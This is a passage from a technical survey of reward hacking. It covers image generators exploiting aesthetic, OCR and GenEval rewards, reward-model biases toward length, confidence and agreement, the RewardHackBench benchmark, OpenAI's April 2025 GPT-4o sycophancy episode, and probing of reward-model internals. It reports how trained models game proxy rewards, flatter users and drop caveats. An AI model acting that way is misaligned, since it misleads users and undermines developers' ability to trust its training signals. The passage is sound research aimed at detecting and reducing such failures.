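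Judged by its WISE total, which fell from 0.469 to 0.451, the 7B model trained on HPS would count as a case of reward hacking. Its aesthetics score rose from 0.553 to 0.653, while realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. But the WISE total is also a weighted sum, and with equal weights the model would score slightly higher after training than before, 0.515 to 0.511. A better starting model probably has less to gain from a crude reward and more to lose, though two model sizes are weak evidence for that.

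Adding ArtifactReward raised the WISE total in every case. For the 1B model trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576, while aesthetics fell from 0.612 to 0.547. Adding the detector to HPS instead raised realism only to 0.481, which suggests that the gain came from covering the neglected dimension rather than from adding just any second reward. However, the scores all come from AI judges, and a judge scoring realism may make the same mistakes as a reward model scoring artifacts.

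### Rewards that check only one thing

Developers can avoid combining several qualities into one score by rewarding a single checkable quality. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that such rewards typically lead to more severe hacking than human-preference scores do. Their generator learned to produce the right objects but omit or simplify the backgrounds.

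In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage. They used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator than Janus-Pro-1B, on two tasks. In the first, the reward was how accurately an optical character recognition (OCR) program could read the text the prompt asked for. In the second, GenEval checked the objects and their number, colour and position. UnifiedReward then rated the pictures from 1 to 5 on three general qualities.

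| Task and training | Trained score | Alignment | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, untrained | 0.584 | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 | 0.449 |
| OCR, Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.871 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 | 0.548 |
| OCR, Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.954 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 | 0.481 |
| OCR, GDRO, 300 steps | 0.872 | 3.28 | 3.74 | 3.24 | 0.570 |
| GenEval, untrained | 0.618 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 | 0.465 |
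| GenEval, Flow-GRPO, 680 steps | 0.852 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 | 0.476 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO, 920 steps | 0.893 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 0.464 |
| GenEval, GDRO, 700 steps | 0.852 | 3.43 | 3.57 | 3.16 | 0.515 |

The score used for training rose while coherence and style fell. Under the OCR reward, lettering grew until it crowded out the rest of the picture, and one map became a giant banner. Under GenEval, pictures became almost flat drawings. Alignment with the prompt kept rising under GenEval because its prompts only name objects and their attributes, so losing the background doesn't contradict the prompt.

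People noticed the falls, even though they look small on a five-point scale. For 20 OCR prompts, 21 people chose the best of four pictures. On general quality, the untrained generator won 33% of the votes, Flow-GRPO at 160 steps won 18%, and Flow-GRPO at 400 steps won 8%. On text accuracy, 83% of the votes were ties between the trained generators. The rise from 0.87 to 0.95 therefore brought almost no visible benefit, even in text accuracy, the one quality the reward was supposed to measure. In one example, the OCR program gave 0.50 to slanted lettering that people could read correctly, and enlarging and straightening it raised the score to 1.0. The reward thus left out picture quality and measured whether a program, rather than a person, could read the text.

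The corrected score is an attempt to include the damage:

corrected score = r × (u − 3) + 0.2

Here r is the trained score and u is the average UnifiedReward rating, excluding alignment for GenEval. The 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw. On OCR, the corrected score rises to 0.548 and then drops to 0.481, which shows where more training stops helping. This drop depends on subtracting 3, which turns a small fall in u into a large proportional loss. Without the subtraction, the product r × u would keep rising, from 2.00 to 2.96 to 3.14. Wang and colleagues chose 3 because most ratings lie between 3 and 4, so the range of the rating scale sets the trade-off between readable text and good pictures. The corrected score is a reasonable warning sign but a poor way to judge which generator is better, because it still ranks the 400-step generator above the untrained one, which won four times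 as many votes for quality.

### The training method also matters

GDRO, Wang and colleagues' own method, learns from pictures made in advance, 16 per prompt. It trains the generator to reproduce the reward's ranking of these pictures, with an extra term that keeps the generator likely to produce the top picture in each group. When both methods had an OCR score of 0.87, GDRO's pictures won 34% of the quality votes and Flow-GRPO's won 18%. Both generators were trained on the same reward, so the reward can't explain the difference.

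In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Flow-GRPO improved pictures slowly for about 500 epochs, and then artifacts appeared across almost all prompts. The artifacts present at epoch 830 were gone at epoch 835. The reward model's blind spots did not change between those two epochs, so some artifacts probably come from unstable training rather than from those blind spots.

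A stronger KL penalty seems to help less. Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without the penalty at similar reward levels and saw similar hacking in both, and the penalty had mostly slowed training.

### Brightness, composition and colour

Human-preference models also have biases of their own. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, studied inpainting, in which a model fills a masked part of a picture. They generated 16 candidates for each masked picture, took the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair, and used DPO to train on such pairs. They repeated this with nine reward models and two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. GPT-4 then rated the results for brightness, composition and colour, where higher means brighter, more intricate and more vivid:

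| Inpainting model | Pairs chosen by | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble of nine | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble of nine | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

Yuan and colleagues traced the difference to the votes. In 1,000 pairs from HPSv2's training data, winners scored 4.1 points higher than losers on colour and 3.6 higher on composition. In 1,000 pairs from PickScore's data, the gaps were −0.2 and 0.2. This explains HPSv2's preference for vivid pictures well, but not the preference for dim and muted ones that the researchers attribute to PickScore, because neither vivid nor muted pictures win more often in PickScore's data. PickScore may be neutral on these qualities,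 which would make its pictures look muted beside HPSv2's.

The same bias can help one generator and hurt another. BrushNet's pictures are already vivid. On BrushBench, an inpainting benchmark, GPT-4 rated them 79.4 before training, 79.9 after training on HPSv2's pairs, and 82.7 after training on PickScore's. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures start out plainer, and they scored slightly higher with HPSv2's pairs (84.7) than with PickScore's (84.2). That 0.5-point gap is within the noise of GPT-4's ratings, but the 2.8-point gap for BrushNet is not.

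### Ensembles of reward models

One remedy is to average several reward models in the hope that their biases cancel. Yuan and colleagues ranked the candidate images under each of nine models and used the mean rank to pick the winner and the loser. Ranks put the models on the same scale, so a model that gives larger scores can't dominate the average.

In the first round of tests, the ensemble never got the highest GPT-4 rating. PickScore beat it on BrushNet and HPSv2 beat it on FLUX.1 Fill, usually by less than a point. Its advantage is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance which reward model suits which generator. It also held up better with more training data. When the researchers increased the number of HPSv2's pairs, four reward models kept scoring the results higher while GPT-4's ratings eventually fell, so those four models probably share some biases, which averaging their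 scores would not cancel.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is still open to hacking, and their follow-up suggests that part of the problem lies in how training uses its scores. They replaced the mean rank with an average win rate, the share of other candidates that a picture beats. With equal weights and no ties, this produces the same order. But DPO keeps widening the gap between winner and loser, whereas the new loss aims for a gap in proportion to their win rates. GPT-4's rating of FLUX.1 Fill rose from 87.6 to 88.5, while several reward models' scores dropped. The researchers also gave two of the nine reward models extra weight to offset the shared biases, so the new loss may not account for the whole gain. Weighting each reward model by GPT-4's ratings of its results raised the score to 89.2, but GPT-4's ratings then determined both the weights and the final score.

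*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a small ensemble to detect possible reward hacking. It trains on one reward and compares each picture's rank in its batch under that reward with its rank under Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. A picture is suspect if the training reward ranks it far higher than the other two do, and the KL penalty applies only to the most suspect 10% or so. The paper reports that this is enough to prevent hacking. The method should work well against giant lettering, which other scorers rate poorly. It offers less protection against misshapen limbs, since Aesthetic Score got 0.42 on Hong and colleagues' pairs.

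### One number or a missing dimension?

The OCR and GenEval rewards merge very few qualities into one number, but generators still hacked them because neither reward measures the rest of the picture. This is evidence against the idea that merging causes hacking. *Read It Back* (2026) also found large differences between single-number rewards meant to measure how well a picture matches its prompt. Training a generator on a vision-language model's 1-to-5 rating lowered the generator's GenEval score by 6.3 points, while training it on the probability the model assigns to the prompt, given the picture, raised the score.

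Other results show that a dimension can get worse even when the reward includes it. *RULER* (2026) describes a model that writes vector graphics, trained on CLIP, Aesthetic Score and HPS together. On illustrations, Aesthetic Score rose sharply while CLIP fell from 0.244 to 0.196. On icons, the model added so many overlapping strokes and repeated decorations that the average drawing took 6,300 tokens instead of 300. The likelier cause here is the rate at which the combined reward trades one dimension for another.

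A reward can also fail on dimensions it covers, because training finds inputs on which its score is erratic. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a run in which HPS rose while other scores and visual quality got worse. Smoothing the reward model, without retraining it, improved all the scores.

In the closest thing to a direct test, *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards and varied only how they combined them. A plain weighted sum reached 1.16 on ImageReward, which was not among the five. Computing a separate advantage for each reward and then averaging with fixed, equal weights reached 1.45, and letting the weights adapt during training reached 1.52. On GenEval, which was among the five, the results were 0.92, 0.86 and 0.93. So the combining rule matters even when the dimensions stay the same. But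 Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for their training loss, a weighted average of the separate updates equals one update on the weighted average of the advantages, so each picture still ends up with one number.

A cleaner experiment would vary the dimensions and the combining rule independently. Annotators would rate pictures on fidelity, object correctness, layout and perceptual quality, and researchers would fit one scorer to each. They would then train four copies of the same generator:

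| Combining rule | Object correctness left out | All four dimensions included |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| Weights that shift towards any measured dimension that is falling | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |

If missing dimensions cause the damage, object correctness should fall in copies 1 and 3 but stay steady in copies 2 and 4. If fixed exchange rates cause it, some dimension should fall in copy 2 and recover in copy 4. A fifth copy, trained on a reward model fitted only to overall votes, would show how much damage comes from learning from votes, provided copy 2 uses the weights that best predict those same votes. All five need the same training method, since GDRO and Flow-GRPO did different amounts of damage at the same score. The comparison should cover several points in training. People would have to give the final ratings, on each dimension and overall, because every automatic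 judge in these studies misses some flaws.

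## Reward hacking in language models

People who compare two chatbot answers want them to be correct, helpful and safe, but length, tone and agreement with their own views also sway them. A reward model fitted to their choices merges all of these into one score. Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will cure their flu, and adds that they think so. The correct answer, that antibiotics don't work on viruses, takes one sentence. A wrong answer that agrees with the user, sounds certain and runs to three headed sections can still get the higher score if length, tone and agreement together carry enough weight.

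### Why length and confidence are cheap

Annotators see length and tone at a glance, whereas factual errors take effort to find. Style is also easier for the policy to change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much light training changes the frequency of any yes-or-no feature of the answers:

change in frequency ≈ p (1 − p) × score gap / β

Here p is the share of the base policy's answers that have the feature, the score gap is how much higher those answers score on average, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

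Suppose a confident tone and a correct answer each add one point to the score. On a hard question, half of the base policy's answers might sound confident while only 1% are correct. The factor p(1 − p) is then 0.25 for confidence and 0.0099 for correctness, so light training changes tone about 25 times as much as correctness. Heavier training closes this gap only slowly. If the two features are independent, the best policy at β = 0.5 sounds confident 88% of the time and is correct 7% of the time. Both features earn the same reward, so the imbalance comes entirely from how often the base policy already produces each one.

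Surface features also raise the score on almost any prompt. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, none of which requires knowledge of the subject. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised a model's rationale alignment score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the right vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

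### True quality rises, then falls

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models that are now long obsolete. The researchers wanted to know how far one can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people to judge every setting was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

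The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

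Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy.

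The target in this experiment was a single score from one gold model, so conflicting standards among annotators can't explain the fall in that score. Independent, normally distributed noise wouldn't explain it either, because such noise only slows the gains. The proxies may still have weighted features of the answers differently from the gold model. A bigger limitation is that the gold model is also a reward model fitted to human votes. If it overrates long answers, extra length counts as true improvement, and quality as people would judge it on reflection may peak before the gold score does.

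*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) later found the same curve with a more objective measure, the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As n grew, ordinary best-of-n sampling first raised accuracy and then lowered it, while a more pessimistic selection method kept it rising. The survey by Wang and colleagues that proposed the Proxy Compression Hypothesis cites evidence that DPO and similar methods degrade in much the same way. It also reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

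Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their idealised model, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. K limits how far the policy can move, and M limits how many answers the data can distinguish. If K exceeds log M, the extra optimisation can't bring further gains and risks exploiting the proxy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

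Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold score with noise-free labels, and the pattern held when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Returns diminish steeply under both formulas, even though the gold model has none of the inconsistencies of human voters.

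### Biases in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models for specific biases. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench2 leaderboard, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model write a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) to each GSM8K problem, then expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after a correction the researchers developed.

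| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Short, corrected model | Long, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length and mostly favoured the longer text. The newer models have the opposite bias, apparently because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Penalising padding is reasonable, but AllenAI's model picked the wrong solution 44% of the time when the right one was long.

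All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. When both answers to a multiple-choice maths question were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B gave the hedged one the higher score less than 1% of the time. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain even when its answer is a guess.

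Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, also persisted. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. AllenAI's otherwise strong model did so 58% of the time.

Two other biases, towards answer order and towards the writing styles of particular language models, had not been reported before in reward models. When the options for a maths question appeared in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, though the gap was at most about 3 points on the other three datasets. To test for the style bias, the researchers measured how likely each text was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated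 this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. They don't prove a bias towards style itself, because some language models also write better answers.

### Correcting one bias at a time

The correction works on the reward model's internal features h, a list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the score. For length, Fein and colleagues averaged the features of long correct solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction v, which they remove before scoring:

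h_new = h − (v·h) v

Correcting for length needs no retraining. The correction nearly closed the length gap for DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-8B and narrowed it for the others, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B wasn't statistically significant. A similar correction reduced the average penalty for hedging to about zero. It helped less with answer order, where Skywork-Llama-8B's gap fell only from 24 points to 19.

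The length correction slightly lowered accuracy on RewardBench2, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 sampling on GSM8K, the average share of correct answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, so removing a clear bias made little difference to correctness there. The hedging correction also made scoring worse on multiple-choice maths questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer. Before the correction, the model always scored a plain correct answer above the same answer with a hedge. Afterwards, it did so 60% of the time.

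Sycophancy was hard to correct this way, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right. The reward model apparently represents "the user suggested this" together with signs that the suggestion is correct, and a single direction can't separate them.

Correcting one bias can also worsen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, using GRPO with a length penalty of up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens of answer. The answers got shorter as intended, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

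Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. This could happen because, in the formula for normally distributed qualities, a penalty of λ per unit of length changes average confidence by −λ × Cov(length, confidence) / β. If hedging makes answers longer, the covariance is negative, so the penalty raises average confidence even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

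The reward model in this experiment was Skywork-Llama-8B, whose accuracy had fallen by 27 points when correct answers contained a hedge. Yet training the chatbot with this reward model and no length penalty didn't make it overconfident. A bias that is obvious in test pairs therefore doesn't always affect the policy, and one that looks harmless may start to affect it after another bias is corrected.

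Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether correcting a reward model removed a bias or shifted it to another feature, even if the true reward of every answer is known. To find out, developers have to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and measure several features of its outputs. None of the 30 published mitigation studies that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

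### RewardHackBench

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of more specific faults. It contains 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one "hacked", and covers 13 patterns in five categories. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping the length and structure, and law students checked the results. The hacked answers are on average only 1% longer, so a preference for length can't explain much of any preference for them. The other 419 pairs come from an older general-purpose benchmark.

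The table shows how often eight open reward models gave the good answer the higher score on the 967 test pairs. Random guessing would get 50%. The last column gives the average after the researchers edited the models.

| Category | Flaw in the hacked answer | Worst model | Average | Average after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | Answers a related but different prompt | 47% | 67% | 73% |
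| Surface mimicry | Fake or unsupported authority | 55% | 75% | 84% |
| Sycophancy | Sides with the user too much, or drops caveats | 63% | 77% | 90% |
| Broken reasoning | Missing steps or reversed legal burdens | 66% | 79% | 89% |
| Style over substance | Polished writing that hides errors | 72% | 80% | 79% |

The reward models did worst when the bad answer had appropriate hedges removed, a weakness the category averages hide. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the good answer in only 21% of these pairs and FsfairX in 40%, while the best model reached 77%. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models penalize expressions of doubt. The pairs here were legal and policy answers, where a missing caveat can be a serious error. Larger models were not always more robust. A 3-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 83% over all patterns, compared with 80% for a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model.

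Liu and colleagues' remedy, HARVE, edits the reward head, the list of weights w that turns the internal features into a score r = w·h. For each model, they chose the three or four professional patterns it handled worst. They took the training pairs in which it had preferred the hacked answer, and averaged the difference in features between the two answers. This gives one direction per pattern. If P projects onto the space that these directions span, the new weights are

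w_new = w − α P w

With α = 1, those directions don't affect the model's score. But the chosen values ran from 1.1 to 2.5, which reverses the sign of the original weight, so the edited models penalise features they used to reward. That could cause the same kind of overcorrection as with length.

On the chosen patterns, the models preferred the good answer 86% of the time on average, up from 62%. The better of two retraining methods reached 70%. (The paper's text gives the gain as 21.1 points, but its detailed results average 24.) On the remaining patterns, five models improved slightly and three got worse by up to 2 points. On the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, the average rose from 56% to 62%, but one model accounted for half of that gain, and the researchers had also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α.

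The edit does more than remove a general preference for polished responses. When Liu and colleagues removed only a general style direction, results on the chosen patterns got about a point worse on average, while removing the full directions improved them by 17 points. They didn't train a policy with the edited models, though, so they can't rule out the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

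### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested when reward models score sycophantic answers higher, using questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. They had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the scores predicted the effect of sampling on answers they weren't based on. A reward model can therefore score corrections higher on average and still make a large minority of answers more sycophantic.

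Some researchers trace the problem to people's votes on answers, and conjecture that it is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who holds a false belief is more likely than an independent annotator to reward a chatbot for agreeing with it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot collect this kind of feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training on simulated user feedback can produce harmful behaviour targeted at particular users.

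### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with a combination of reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its behaviour guidelines and liked by users. The weight given to each signal affects the result. The April update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback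 can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The other changes involved memory and fresher data, among other things, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. A weighted sum can produce this pattern. Suppose the existing signals score a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.4 points. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores lower, but all three together put it ahead by 0.2, and training then makes flattery more common instead of less.

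Adding a signal can also weaken the others even if their weights stay the same. If training rescales the total reward to a fixed spread, as GRPO does, adding a second, unrelated signal with the same spread reduces the first signal's contribution to each advantage by 29%. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it weights its reward signals or whether it rescales rewards this way.

The account is also only an "early assessment", and OpenAI published no comparison of training with and without the thumbs signal, so it doesn't show how much that signal contributed or whether adding the signals together caused the sycophancy. Nor is it evidence that keeping scores separate is enough, because OpenAI already had several signals and could set their weights. Its release checks included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard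 evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Judged by those users' immediate reactions, the update was an improvement. It counts as reward hacking only if the intended quality includes users' longer-term good, the standard OpenAI applied afterwards.

A later and much less serious case offers better evidence about a single reward signal. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company compared training outputs with and without those words under its various rewards. The reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Having a separate score for that personality made the habit traceable, but mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI removed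 the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it also had the habit.

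## What can be learned from inside a scalar reward model

An answer with 5 points for correctness and 2 for tone gets the same score, 7, as one with 2 for correctness and 5 for tone. Someone who sees only the total can't tell why either answer beat one that scored 6, or what to improve in it. Likewise, if the average score rises from 7 to 8 during training, the policy may have gained a point for correctness, or gained two for tone and lost one for correctness.

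Kao and colleagues make this complaint about image reward models and replace the score with readable criteria. But a reward model computes much more than its score, which the reward head calculates from the model's internal features, or activations:

r = w · h + b

The score is r = w · h + b, where h is the vector of activations at the answer's final token (4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model), w is the head's weights and b is a constant. The activations can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting r, so h may still contain information that is missing from the score.

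If h contains information about whether an answer is correct but w doesn't use it, retraining the head may be enough to fix the score. Changing the head can't help if h lacks that information, so the developer needs a better network or better data. With labelled data, developers can even fit a separate head for each quality.

### Six probing tasks

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property off a network's activations. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench from six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They freeze the reward model, run it on 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers per task, and train one linear layer to predict the label from h. They then measure that layer's accuracy on about 1,000 new answers. The easy version has two labels per task, such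 as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. These are the results for four of the reward models, in per cent:

| Task (easy version) | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Eurus-RM-7B | RM-Mistral-7B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 82.2 | 67.3 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 69.9 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
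| Complexity | 91.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 82.2 |
| Average | 79.6 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| Average on the hard version | 67.0 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 44.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences well but that none ranks high on every dimension. The models differ in their harmlessness results but hardly at all in their complexity results, where five of the sixteen models in the paper's main comparison have exactly 90.9%. We would expect this if the probes gave nearly every answer the most common label, and 91% would then be little evidence about the reward model. The drop on the hard version also suggests that the averages on the easy version make the weaker models look better than they are.

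The researchers also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs each, and used each one to train a chatbot. Reward models with higher probe accuracy produced chatbots with higher win rates, with correlations above 0.8 on every dimension. Probes may therefore offer a way to compare reward models without training a chatbot with each one. But the correlation doesn't show that the probed information made the chatbots better, because more preference data could have raised both probe accuracy and win rates.

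### Represented is not the same as used

Suppose h contained only two numbers, one for correctness and one for tone, and w gave tone a positive weight and correctness a weight of zero. A probe could recover correctness perfectly from h, but correctness would have no effect on the score. If correct answers also tended to have a better tone, the score would still correlate with correctness. Testing whether correctness affects the score therefore requires changing that number alone and checking whether the score changes.

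*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test of this kind for language models. The test deletes the directions in the activations from which a linear probe can read a property, then measures how the model's behaviour changes. Deleting the same number of random directions serves as a control. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much that property mattered for the task.

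In a reward model, part of this test is arithmetic. Deleting a direction v of length 1 from h changes the score by −(v·h)(w·v), so the score depends on that direction only if w·v isn't zero. Several directions can carry the same information, so a zero for one of them doesn't show that the score ignores that information. Fein and colleagues used a probe to find the direction for length and then removed it, which changed the scores. MRMBench's accuracies don't involve w, so they show what the activations represent but only correlate with what the reward model does.

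Wang and colleagues propose a second method, inference-time probing, to identify the qualities a particular score relies on. For each task, they group validation answers by label and average each group's activations to get a centroid. They measure the distance from a new answer's activations, h, to every centroid. When an answer is close to the harmlessness centroids, as a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb is, they infer that its score relies on harmlessness. But this calculation also leaves out w. Moving h perpendicular to w changes the distances without changing the score, so the distances show which answers the new one resembles but not what determined its score.

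A large distance from every centroid can still warn that a score is unreliable. The researchers trained a chatbot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and discarded any sampled answer that was far from every centroid. The resulting chatbot won 62.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 57.4% when they kept all the answers and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random.

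### Attribution through the reward head

A transformer builds h by addition. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total. Because the reward head is linear, the score splits into the same parts:

r = w · embedding + Σ w · (attention output) + Σ w · (MLP output) + b

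where the sums run over the layers. The split is exact except for a normalisation step just before the head. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a software library around this formula and argues that a reward model is in several ways easier to analyse than a text generator. A generator outputs a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so an analyst has to choose which token to explain, and a long answer involves hundreds of such predictions. A reward model outputs one number for the whole answer, and w fixes the direction to look in. Preference pairs also provide a natural contrast between a better and a worse answer.

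However, the parts of the sum are contributions from components of the network, which needn't correspond to qualities. Nadaf analysed two reward models, a Skywork model with a single score and ArmoRM, which has 19 labelled objectives, on pairs that tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In the Skywork model, the ten components that contributed most were nearly the same for all four qualities, with overlaps of 82% to 100%. In ArmoRM, the overlaps were 43% to 67%. For the single-score model, attribution therefore shows that the score is formed in the last few layers, but it hardly distinguishes safety from helpfulness.

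Attribution is also only observational. To test causal effects, Nadaf used activation patching, which runs the model on the preferred answer, replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected answer, and measures the change in score. Components with large contributions did not reliably have large causal effects. The rank correlation between the two measures across the 64 components was −0.26 on average for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30 points.

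Nadaf explains this by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when one late component changes. That can't be true of the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. The measurement may be at fault. For example, if the two answers differ in length, their final tokens may not line up when the outputs are swapped. The correlations are also based on only one pair per quality for each model. A mismatch is less surprising for early layers, because everything later depends on them and attribution counts only their direct contribution to the total.

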